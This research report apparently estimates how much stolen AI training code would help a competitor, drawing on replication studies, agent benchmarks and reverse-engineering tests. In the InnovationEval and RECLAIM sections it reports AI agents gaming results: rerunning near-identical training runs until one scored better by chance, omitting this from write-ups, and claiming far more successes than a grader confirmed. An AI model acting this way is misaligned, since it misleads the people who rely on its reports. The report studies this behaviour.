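In an invented example with *r*₀ = 0 and *B* = 1, one recipe has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there in 1,000 chip-hours, while a second has a ceiling of 0.7 but needs 3,000 to get halfway. The first leads 0.25 to 0.175 after 1,000 chip-hours but trails 0.45 to 0.525 after 9,000. The study found this pattern with larger batches, which slow early progress but raise the ceiling. A stolen configuration from a full-size run would spare the thief the mistake of choosing a recipe because it leads in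 a short run.

AI agents may make the search more efficient. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model proposes training settings and stops bad runs early. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the trained model's test accuracy was 61.5%, against 44.0% for default GRPO. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 39.5%, worse than not searching at all. Accuracy with Opus fell to 49.5% when it could see only the reward and not the other measurements from each run, which suggests that detailed logs are worth having.

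### Do these details stay secret for long?

Stolen details lose their value once somebody publishes them, and the DAPO changes spread quickly. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced methods into seven open training frameworks. DAPO's higher clipping limit reached the first of them one day after publication, and its other techniques followed within 17 days. Among recent methods that a framework adopted, the median delay was 30 days.

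However, of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method, only 37 reached any of the seven frameworks. A reader of the literature therefore has far too many candidates to test. Testing them all at 4,000 chip-hours each would take 6.4 million chip-hours, more than three times the Apertus total. A competitor's code would show which methods the competitor had kept, and that may be worth more than any single trick.

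Failures are even harder to find in public. Pan searched 7,075 discussion threads from the seven frameworks and found 48 that reported a training failure, 23 of which named no cause. Developers also disclose little themselves. In six of 13 reports on large open-weight models, the developer stated that it had used at least one of the 13 most widely adopted methods. Pan could time the spread of published methods only, so the 30-day median doesn't apply to methods that a company keeps secret.

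PPO's details took much longer to become common knowledge, even though the code was public from the start. The list of 37 details came out almost five years after the algorithm, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a table of them. The higher clipping limit probably spread faster because its inventors named it and explained its purpose, whereas nobody had drawn attention to Adam's constant.

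A detail may work for only one model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that most reinforcement learning techniques for language models are sensitive to the type of model, the data, the reward and other settings, and notes that papers recommend conflicting solutions to the same problem. In *R³L* (2026), changing the format in which models had to write their answers lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 models by about seven points on a set of school mathematics problems, but hardly affected a Llama model. Stolen settings are therefore less useful to a thief who trains a different model. Papers are less useful too, since their advice may also fail on his model.

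Some details may not be needed. *JustRL* (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models in a single stage with fixed settings. The results matched or beat those of more elaborate recipes, with half the computing. A thief who wanted a small model of this kind might do better with a simple public recipe than with a complicated stolen one. For larger runs, the evidence suggests that the details do matter. Khatri and colleagues kept their first tests short partly because some choices became unstable beyond 4,000 chip-hours.

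## Replication studies: how much released code helps human researchers

A detail missing from a paper matters less if a good researcher can work it out from the rest. Several groups have counted how often researchers manage this with published machine learning results. A reproduction reruns the original code, and a replication rebuilds the result without it, though researchers often use the two words the other way round. If reproductions succeed much more often than replications, the code probably contains something that readers can't easily get from the paper.

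### Rebuilding 255 papers without their code

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, recorded his attempts to replicate methods from 255 papers. He began these attempts between 2012 and 2017, many of them for a software library he was writing. Raff reports in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) that he succeeded with 162 of the papers, or 63.5%. He counted an attempt as a success when his own program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and he left out any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding.

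Raff then tested which of 26 features of a paper were associated with successful replication. The strongest association was with readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a full implementation. When one reading was enough, he always succeeded. This measure is partly circular, since a paper that is hard to implement gets more readings. Among the less subjective features, he did better with papers that gave their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people choose before training) and with papers that had more tables, and worse with papers that had more equations per page.

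Help from the authors made a big difference. For 50 papers, Raff emailed the authors. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. These 50 were probably the harder papers, since he replicated 46% of them, against 68% of the other 205. Raff points out that a reply may also have motivated him to keep going. Still, much of the knowledge he lacked seems to have been relational in Collins's sense, meaning that people can pass it on when asked.

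He never replicated a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He suggests that the connections between machines, the job scheduling and the more complicated code may have made these papers harder to replicate. AI developers keep this kind of software private, so this may be the most relevant result in the study. But it comes from one person who was mainly interested in simpler methods. ByteDance's well-equipped DAPO team beat DeepSeek's score without DeepSeek's code.

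Some of Raff's failed replications might have succeeded if he had kept going. His longest successful one took four and a half years, on and off. He therefore suggests studying how long a replication takes, as well as whether it succeeds. Replication time would be close to a measure of time saved.

### Success rates with and without code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried papers of both kinds. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and spent at most 40 hours on each. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, including the paper on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. The other 22 came out as follows:

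| Authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Success or partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |

The study's list of individual papers labels a few results differently, but applying the study's definitions to the listed percentages gives the same totals.

The team defined "success" generously, judging only the experiments that it finished. It counted one paper with code as a success after one of its ten experiments worked, and one without code as a partial success because a single experiment out of 68 agreed with the original. The team never finished all the experiments in any paper with code, usually because time ran out or part of the code was missing.

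The sample is also small, and if code made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up by chance about 6% of the time. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, applied the two rates to papers from five leading conferences and estimated that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Their estimate rises because more researchers now share code and data, but it adds no evidence about how much code helps, since both rates come from the same 22 attempts.

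Gundersen's team concludes that the quality of the code hardly matters as long as there is some. Five papers came with code for their method but not for their experiments, and the team replicated four of them at least partly. The conclusion is partly an artefact, because only papers with code can have bad code, and replication succeeded for six of the seven papers with code anyway.

Problems with data were worse. In five studies the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and in four the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any of the studies with these problems. A thief who took training code but no data might run into the same problems, although the code for a data pipeline should show how the developer divided the data.

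Without code, Gundersen's team succeeded about half as often as Raff did. Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's 63.5% is probably too high for machine learning in general, because he chose papers that suited his library and got better at similar methods as he went along. He also had years, while they had 40 hours. The two no-code rates differ by 30 percentage points, more than half of the 53-point gap between the rows of the table, so success depends heavily on who is trying and for how long. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *RECLAIM* that AI agents also do worst on papers without code.

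### Released code often fails to run

Gundersen's 86% looks high compared with the results of larger audits. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) wrote a program to rerun notebooks, which are files that combine code with text and results. The program tried to run every Python notebook in their collection that came with a standard list of dependencies (the outside software the code needs).

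| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Dependencies listed | 15,817 |
| All dependencies installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the original results | 879 |

Only 5.6% of the notebooks ran to completion, but the program running them did not repair errors, many of which a person could have fixed in minutes. Of the notebooks that did finish, 73% reproduced the original results exactly, so the main difficulty was getting the code to run.

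Other audits found similar problems. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* summarises a study of public notebooks on GitHub in which 24% ran. Common errors included missing software modules and missing files. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that 25% of the R files in a Harvard data archive ran the first time.

Many authors never record the environment, meaning the software and versions with which their code worked. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) examined 6,098 GitHub repositories from papers on language models. Authors had specified an environment in about 63% of them, and another 460 repositories were empty, deleted or contained only documentation. Medical researchers do worse. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found a list of dependencies in 37.6% of 380 repositories, and version numbers in only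 21.6%. Version numbers matter because a later release of the same package may behave differently or be incompatible with the old code.

Results improve when people repair small faults. In *The state of play of reproducibility in Statistics* (2022), 47 papers had code, and the code for 26 of them ran, sometimes only after fixes. The code for another 16 could not run, for example because key files were missing. Results improve even more when somebody enforces a standard. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* tested papers from journals with policies on sharing code and data, and could reproduce more than 85% of their claims. Those analyses are much simpler than training a model, but the figure suggests that a lot of public code fails because nobody had a reason to make it run elsewhere.

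### Does code help if nobody understands it?

Raff and Farris later argued, in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), that researchers had put too much faith in released code and that conferences should not require authors to submit it. They reason that a method published without code spreads only if other people can rebuild it from the paper, which tests the method and pushes its authors to explain it properly. If the code is available, people can use the method without noticing that the paper's explanation is wrong.

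Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers used and studied it through the released code, and it took six years for anyone to publicly document that the code and the paper follow different steps. As far as Raff and Farris know, nobody has rebuilt it from the paper. At least one co-author of a follow-up method, paragraph2vec, failed to reproduce it, and Gundersen's team, working without the original code, got no result from it either.

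This may have been bad for science, but it is a strong example of code worth stealing, because the word2vec code provided a working method that the paper alone did not.

Their other example, the Adam update routine, is less encouraging for a thief. It is simple enough that many people have rebuilt it, but neither the paper nor the code explains how the default settings were chosen. Later researchers got much better results in some cases by changing them.

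Even code that works perfectly can be not worth having. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines code released by the social network X, cites a study in which researchers tried to reproduce neural recommendation systems from prestigious conferences. They succeeded with 12, and simple older methods beat 11 of those.

Gundersen and colleagues accept that rerunning code proves little if nobody checks what the code does, but they answer the wider argument with their own result that papers with code did far better. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) had already argued more specifically that someone whose replication fails can compare their program with the original and find where the two behave differently, which is impossible with only the paper.

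*Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* reports that code that no longer ran still helped the paper's authors reconstruct results. The code recorded which data the original researchers had excluded and the order of their steps.

Raff and Farris are concerned with whether a field understands its methods in the long run, which matters less to a thief who only wants to run the code. They don't oppose open code, and they admit that they lack good evidence that withholding it has benefits.

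Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) argue in *Position* that a company that publishes a paper but keeps the code gains only a little time over its competitors if the paper contains enough to rebuild the method. If it doesn't, they argue, the paper has little scientific value. Raff failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers he tried, so the second case is not rare. In the first case, even a small lead could be worth a lot to a company in a close race.

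### Which authors share code, and what they leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of code, because authors choose whether to share it, and those who do may also write clearer papers or choose methods that are easier to repeat. Raff's data allow a partial check because he never looked at the code. If authors who share code wrote clearer papers, he should have replicated more of those papers, but he found no significant relationship between sharing code and replication. However, careful authors may be more likely to share code, while others who share it may leave details out of the paper because they are in the code, and these effects could have cancelled out.

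Gundersen's sample has its own selection problem. The team picked the most cited papers, and people cite a method more if they can use it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, at five major conferences, papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. One of Gundersen's seven papers with code describes XGBoost, a software library with many users to find its faults. Ordinary research code would probably do worse than 86%.

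The projects in these studies are also tiny by a frontier developer's standards. Raff put an algorithm in his hardest category if it took more than 1,500 lines of code, while according to the RAND study, a single algorithmic insight can take tens of thousands of lines. A longer program takes longer to rewrite, so having a copy should save more time, but the copy also takes longer to understand. None of these studies shows which effect is larger.

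A thief might have less trouble running the code than the audits suggest. Academics often upload a repository once and move on, whereas a company's engineers have to run their code every day. Someone who copied a company's internal systems could also get the exact software versions, the configuration files and perhaps a complete saved environment, all of which companies tend to leave out of what they publish. *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes that the code that large online platforms share routinely lacks dependencies, configurations and tuning procedures.

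The thief could also get experiment logs. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit these to reviewers and say they raise hardly any privacy, licensing or security issues. That may be true for an academic paper, but a competitor could have learned from the Apertus team's logs of its failed run.

However, internal code may depend on the company's own storage, data and scheduling software. A thief without these could run into the missing-file errors that stopped so many public notebooks, on a much larger scale.

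Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by giving different people different amounts of material from the same study. *The reliability of replications* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 85 research teams to one of two groups, with more or less access to one published study's materials. That published study came from social science and involved no model training. A similar experiment with large training runs would be expensive because each team would need its own chips and weeks of skilled work.

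## Experiments that give AI agents a paper, a summary or the code

Researchers who use AI agents instead of human teams can afford to give some agents the code and others only a paper, then compare how far they get. In the RECLAIM experiment, Salunkhe and colleagues paid an average of $12.21 per attempt, including the cost of chips. A thief would probably use agents too, which makes them fairly realistic test subjects.

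The drawback is that results go out of date quickly. The two oldest experiments here, AutoExperiment and the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their designs are still useful because they varied what the agent was given while keeping the task the same.

### Working code with a few functions missing

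Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) created the AutoExperiment tasks in *From Reproduction to Replication* by removing parts of complete code. They used the repositories of four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. In each task they deleted the contents of one or more functions, which averaged 26 lines, and asked an agent to rewrite them, run the experiment and report the results. The agent had the rest of the code, the paper without its numerical results, the command that starts the experiment, and a computer with the right software installed. It passed if every result was within 5% of the original code's result.

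| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | First rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

The last column shows the result we would expect if an agent's chance of getting one function right didn't depend on the other. Most of the drop from one missing function to two therefore comes from having to get both right. With at most 100 tasks per setting, the rest of the drop could be luck for the first three models. With five functions missing, most models hardly ever passed.

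The same multiplication can make a complete copy worth much more than a nearly complete one. Suppose a much better agent rewrites each function correctly 99% of the time. It would fill two gaps correctly 98% of the time, but rebuild a program of 200 functions without a mistake only 13% of the time. That 13% is too pessimistic, because in practice the agent would catch some of its mistakes by running the program, but it could miss those that only make a model slightly worse.

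Kim and colleagues also tried withholding the paper. GPT-4o still did fairly well with one function missing, presumably because the surrounding code showed what the function had to do. The paper mattered more as they removed more code. A thief with only a few fragments of a codebase would thus badly need the paper, which would add little to a nearly complete copy.

Kim and colleagues made the task easier than a real thief's would be. They picked well-documented repositories that closely matched their papers, and they installed the software themselves, a step at which most public notebooks fail. But they also limited each attempt to 30 minutes and $1 of model use. When they gave GPT-4o five attempts and counted the best, its success rate with one missing function rose to 48.2%.

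### A working script and a description of the next improvement

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model predicts unseen text to a set accuracy. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Some of their methods also work on much larger models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that one of these methods, the Muon optimizer (a rule for updating a model's weights), was used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

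Each record comes with the script that set it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave an agent the script for one record and had it try to match the next one. They did this for 19 records. The agent got either no hint or one or more of these:

- pseudocode, which lists the changed steps without being a program that runs
- a description of the change in ordinary prose
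- a mini-paper about the change.

They scored each attempt by the fraction of the speedup it recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If the old record is 300 seconds and the new one is 240, an agent that gets down to 270 seconds has recovered 30 of the 60 seconds and scores 0.5. An agent that slows the script to 310 seconds scores −0.17. The benchmark score is the average over all 19 records, so a record that cut two seconds counts as much as one that cut several minutes.

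An agent given a pseudocode hint mostly has to translate the steps into code that fits the existing script. With a prose hint it also has to work out the steps, and with a mini-paper it has to find them among the explanation. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints.

The hints were probably better than an outsider would usually get. DeepSeek-R1 drafted them to describe the change from one record to the next, and the researchers checked and corrected them. A company's paper about its own method might leave out the settings that matter most.

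Zhao and colleagues didn't test agents on the new record's own script, because the agents would have had nothing left to do. They did rerun the human scripts on their own machines and got almost exactly the published times. A copy of the script would therefore score about 1.0 by their measure on matching chips, more than these agents could get from any description. Today's agents would score much higher with the hints, but they couldn't score much higher than the script without beating the record.

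### Papers with whatever their authors released

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues tested newer agents on a wider range of work, drawn from 100 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. From each paper they picked one numerical result that supports the main claim, and chose the version of the experiment that needed the least computing to test it. The agent received the paper, everything its authors had released and limited chip time, and had to reproduce the result within a set tolerance. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from their logs and outputs, because agents' own reports are unreliable.

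| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% | 12% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest of the four agents overall, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best on papers without code. The middle row most resembles a theft of training code, since the agent has the programs but has to train the model itself.

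For DeepSeek's model, the gap between 41% and 12% is too big to be due to chance, but either of the two steps in between could be due to chance. The pooled results from all four agents are stronger evidence that code helps. The agents succeeded in 60 of 268 attempts with code (22%) and 13 of 132 without it (10%).

Code seems to have helped mainly because the agents could just run it. Of the 73 successful attempts, 60 had code to run, and in 58 of those the agent started the experiment with the authors' own program. Without code, the most common failure was to write the whole method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. The failed attempts used only 29% of their chip time on average. This looks like carelessness as much as missing information. Agents also stop early in MirrorCode, where they rebuild a program from its behaviour. If future agents check their work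 more carefully, the advantage of having code could shrink even if papers get no clearer.

On the papers that needed the most computing, up to 96 hours on one H100, the agents succeeded once in 48 attempts and used about 6% of the available chip time. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are also harder in other ways, since more of them require a full training run. Raff also had trouble with papers that needed a cluster. A frontier training run is far larger than any of these experiments, so RECLAIM's success rates are weak evidence of whether an agent could get a frontier codebase working.

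In RECLAIM, as in the studies of human researchers, the papers' authors decided what to release. Each row of the table therefore contains different papers, and the ones without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate the results in the first two rows. Each agent tried each paper only once.

RECLAIM's biggest gap is that Salunkhe and colleagues left out the strongest closed models, Claude, GPT and Gemini, because of the cost. These models might do much better in every row, and RECLAIM doesn't show whether they would gain more or less from code than weaker agents do.

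Two older benchmarks test the ends of this range. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun released code that is known to work, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated it. In PaperBench, agents have to replicate 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the authors' code. A language model grades the attempts against detailed checklists developed with the papers' authors. The checklists allow partial credit, so PaperBench scores aren't comparable with RECLAIM's success rates.

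Developers now also train agents on this kind of task. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) built a large collection of replication tasks that use automatically generated checklists as the reward. They remark that replication typically reveals details that the original paper left underspecified. Agents trained this way should get better at guessing such details, which would reduce the value of code that contains them.

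Agents have nearly mastered CORE-Bench but failed on most RECLAIM papers with complete releases, partly because CORE-Bench excluded papers whose results it couldn't reproduce, whereas RECLAIM's agents had to install whatever had been released and make it run on an unfamiliar cluster. A company's internal code runs every day, so on suitable machines it would probably behave more like the code in CORE-Bench. On other machines the thief would face the installation problems found in RECLAIM, where five of one agent's eight build failures on complete releases came from packages that had no version for the cluster's processors.

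### Starting without any description

A thief's gain also depends on what they could have worked out without stealing anything. In two experiments from 2026, agents got an ordinary training program and had to find the improvements themselves.

The research group Epoch AI calls its version InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that each agent had to invent a training technique for the phase after pretraining that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for the two main models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

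Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Owen and Bye then looked at agents that did know the method, which bears more directly on theft. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the experiment and had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra partially reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score.

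This is the best evidence here that strong recent agents still can't get everything they need from a paper. If the original code reproduces the original score, it would have helped these agents more than knowing the idea. But the test covered only one method and a handful of attempts, and a paper with clearer instructions might have been enough.

The agents also misreported their work. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. Someone who relies on agents to rebuild a method from a paper therefore needs a way to check the result, such as comparing it with the original code.

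The company Prime Intellect got much better results from the NanoGPT speedrun in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs with 18 models in August 2026. This version of the competition counts training steps instead of minutes, and the winning improvements are mostly changes to the optimizer and its settings. Agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but had no description of it and no internet access.

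Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52.2%. The median model closed about a quarter.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. They tested borderline results several times, and after adding a change, they rechecked whether earlier ones still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of a previous record because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 couldn't find any single setting that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. Such pairs are hard to find because a programmer who tests one change at a time will reject both, but anyone who copied the finished script would get them without having to search.

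Luck also affected these results. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model and continued the most promising. But an agent could claim a record only if its script passed on the average of eight training runs with fixed random seeds, a test that a script would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. Fable 5's lead over the others was also far larger than 54 steps.

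### Why Fable 5 succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other

Fable 5 closed most of the gap in the speedrun but achieved nothing in InnovationEval. More computing doesn't explain the difference, because Fable 5 used at most about 1,670 chip-hours in the speedrun (8.7 days on eight chips), just over half of what it had in InnovationEval.

I think this is mainly because the speedrun required less new knowledge. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The published techniques were presumably in Fable 5's training data, and it had to choose, combine and tune them. Owen and Bye, by contrast, deliberately picked a method that wasn't in the models' training data.

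The speedrun also gives quicker feedback and rewards small improvements. An agent can try a change on a tiny model, keep it if it saves twenty training steps, and try another. In InnovationEval the agents had to match the gain from one substantial idea, and a partly correct version may bring no gain.

The 81.7% result is clearly at the high end, even for speedruns. Prime Intellect mentions another test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two tests differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much.

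Comparison with an earlier Prime Intellect experiment fits the idea that seeing other people's code helps in this competition, but doesn't show how much. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in May, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. The agents in that experiment could look at other competitors' submissions. In August the newer Opus 4.8, which could not, only got down to 3,018. But the May agents used about 14,000 chip-hours between them, many times what Opus 4.8 had, and the August rules were stricter, with the starting script alone counting as 40 steps slower.

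The two experiments suggest that some parts of a codebase are worth more to a thief than others. If a developer's settings are a well-tuned combination of published methods, a good agent may recover most of the benefit without any theft, at least for a small model. The search takes more compute for larger models. A hundred experiments at 4,000 chip-hours each, the upper end of the first tests in Khatri's study of reinforcement learning, would take 400,000 chip-hours. A tuned configuration for a large model could therefore be worth stealing even if every method in it is public.

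An unpublished method is harder to replace, because these agents didn't find one on their own. A note describing the method would help, and the code would probably help more, because agents struggled with SDPO even when they had the paper.

Better agents will also change what the code is worth. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that a hundredfold speedup of some parts of research does little for overall progress if the other parts stay slow. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of programming and ten weeks of experiments to choose the right settings. Stolen code that replaces only the programming saves ten weeks out of 20. Once agents program ten times faster, it saves one week out of 11. If the stolen code also contains the right settings, it saves the ten weeks of experiments as well, and faster programming doesn't reduce that saving.

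## Tests of whether AI coding tools make unfamiliar code usable

A thief usually can't use a training codebase as is, because their chips, storage and data differ from the developer's. Someone has to work out what the code does and change it without asking its authors. AI coding tools can now do a lot of this work. They also make it easier to write the same software from scratch, which makes stolen code less valuable.

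### Understanding a program without its authors

Software companies often sell programs as compiled machine instructions, which lack the comments and most of the names that make source code readable. Working out what such a program does is harder than reading a stolen repository, so it is a demanding test of whether AI can understand unfamiliar code.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored each explanation out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best people. These three models took around 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

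The team then gave the models the original source code instead of the version recovered from machine instructions. The open-weight models did better on one of the two programs, but the three closed models showed no statistically significant gain. Two of them had already averaged between 6.0 and 6.8 out of 7, so their scores had little room to rise. For a program this small, a compiled copy seems to give a strong model almost as much information as the source.

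Real programs can be too long for a model to read at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 of them in several groups, and the share that exceeded a million tokens ranged from 1.9% to 39.1% across groups. A frontier developer's repository would probably exceed that limit too, so an agent would have to choose which parts to read. Naur's group B seems to have found that choice hard.

A thief using a weak model might not notice when the model fails. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model barely examined the program and then wrote a full explanation with invented details.

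Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, used larger programs that no model could have seen in training. Experts spent over 5,000 hours on the project, writing 19 programs that averaged about 17,000 lines and compiling them into 262 versions. Each version came with six tasks, such as decoding files in an unknown format. With its safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88% of attempts. The public version of Astra often refused the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, completed all six for only two of the 262 versions.

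Familiar code took much less time and money to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol needed ten minutes and about $2 for a compression program made of public code with some 200 changed lines, compared with 95 minutes and $31 for an original compression program of realistic size. A thief's agents would probably get through code from public frameworks quickly and spend most of their effort on the developer's own additions, which are the parts most worth stealing.

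### Changing someone else's codebase

Agents are less reliable when they have to change a large codebase. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets tasks in open-source repositories and grades each change by criteria meant to test whether the project's maintainers would accept it. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. Naur described similar faults in group B's patches, but a thief who wants only one trained model could tolerate some of them.

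Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to a thief's situation, because its tasks use private production code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, every invoice is missing tax, and the agent has to make the system charge each business's customers correctly. The businesses follow different rules, so the agent has to combine the instructions with what it finds in the code and the connected services. Even the best of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only 38.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8%. The order of the models means little, because there were only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each.

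Newer models don't replace a thief's engineers either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to do work on their own projects with AI tools than without them, according to METR's summary beside Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), the announcement of a later benchmark. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest. It is also a poor guide to theft, because the developers knew their code well and had little need for a tool to explain it, while a thief's engineers would have much more to gain from one.

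METR's later benchmark gives a very different picture of what AI can do, but it tests agents working alone, not how much they speed up a human developer.

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR funded and helped develop, tests whether AI agents can rebuild 25 existing programs, from small utilities to programming language interpreters. The agent can read the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input and see the output. It has no access to the source code or the internet.

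Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the rebuilt version gives exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can check its work against about two thirds of them, but the rest stay hidden, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass by running the original either.

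The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Stronger models have appeared since June. Epoch AI's leaderboard now covers only the 15 larger programs, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

The clearest comparison with human work comes from gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for analysing evolutionary trees. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. By that estimate, it was between 6 and 49 times faster than an engineer working 40 hours a week. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. A single attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

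Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, according to the benchmark's paper, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 466*. The hardest was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The paper describes successful rebuilds of large programs, including pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports instead that every model failed on all of the largest programs, but the paper is the better authority because it comes from the people who ran the tests.

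Twenty-two of the 25 programs are now public as test material, and the models had probably seen many of the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and had failed on some that did, so it can't explain all the results. It may still have helped, and Spence's compression test suggests that it can help a lot.

Agents rely heavily on access to the original program. Meta's ProgramBench sets the same kind of task for 200 programs, including the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the four leading agents Meta analysed spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to see what it did.

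### Video games and old business systems

Hobbyists have for years rebuilt the source code of video games, usually to modify the games or move them to new machines. This is called decompilation, and a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site where many of these projects tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator as explaining that AI had broken the community side of the work. The administrator says that AI speeds up decompilation significantly when people guide it and review its code, but also complains that opportunists rush out versions of games that barely work.

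TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that many of the recent successes build on five or six years of volunteer work. AI mostly did the final part, where such projects used to stall.

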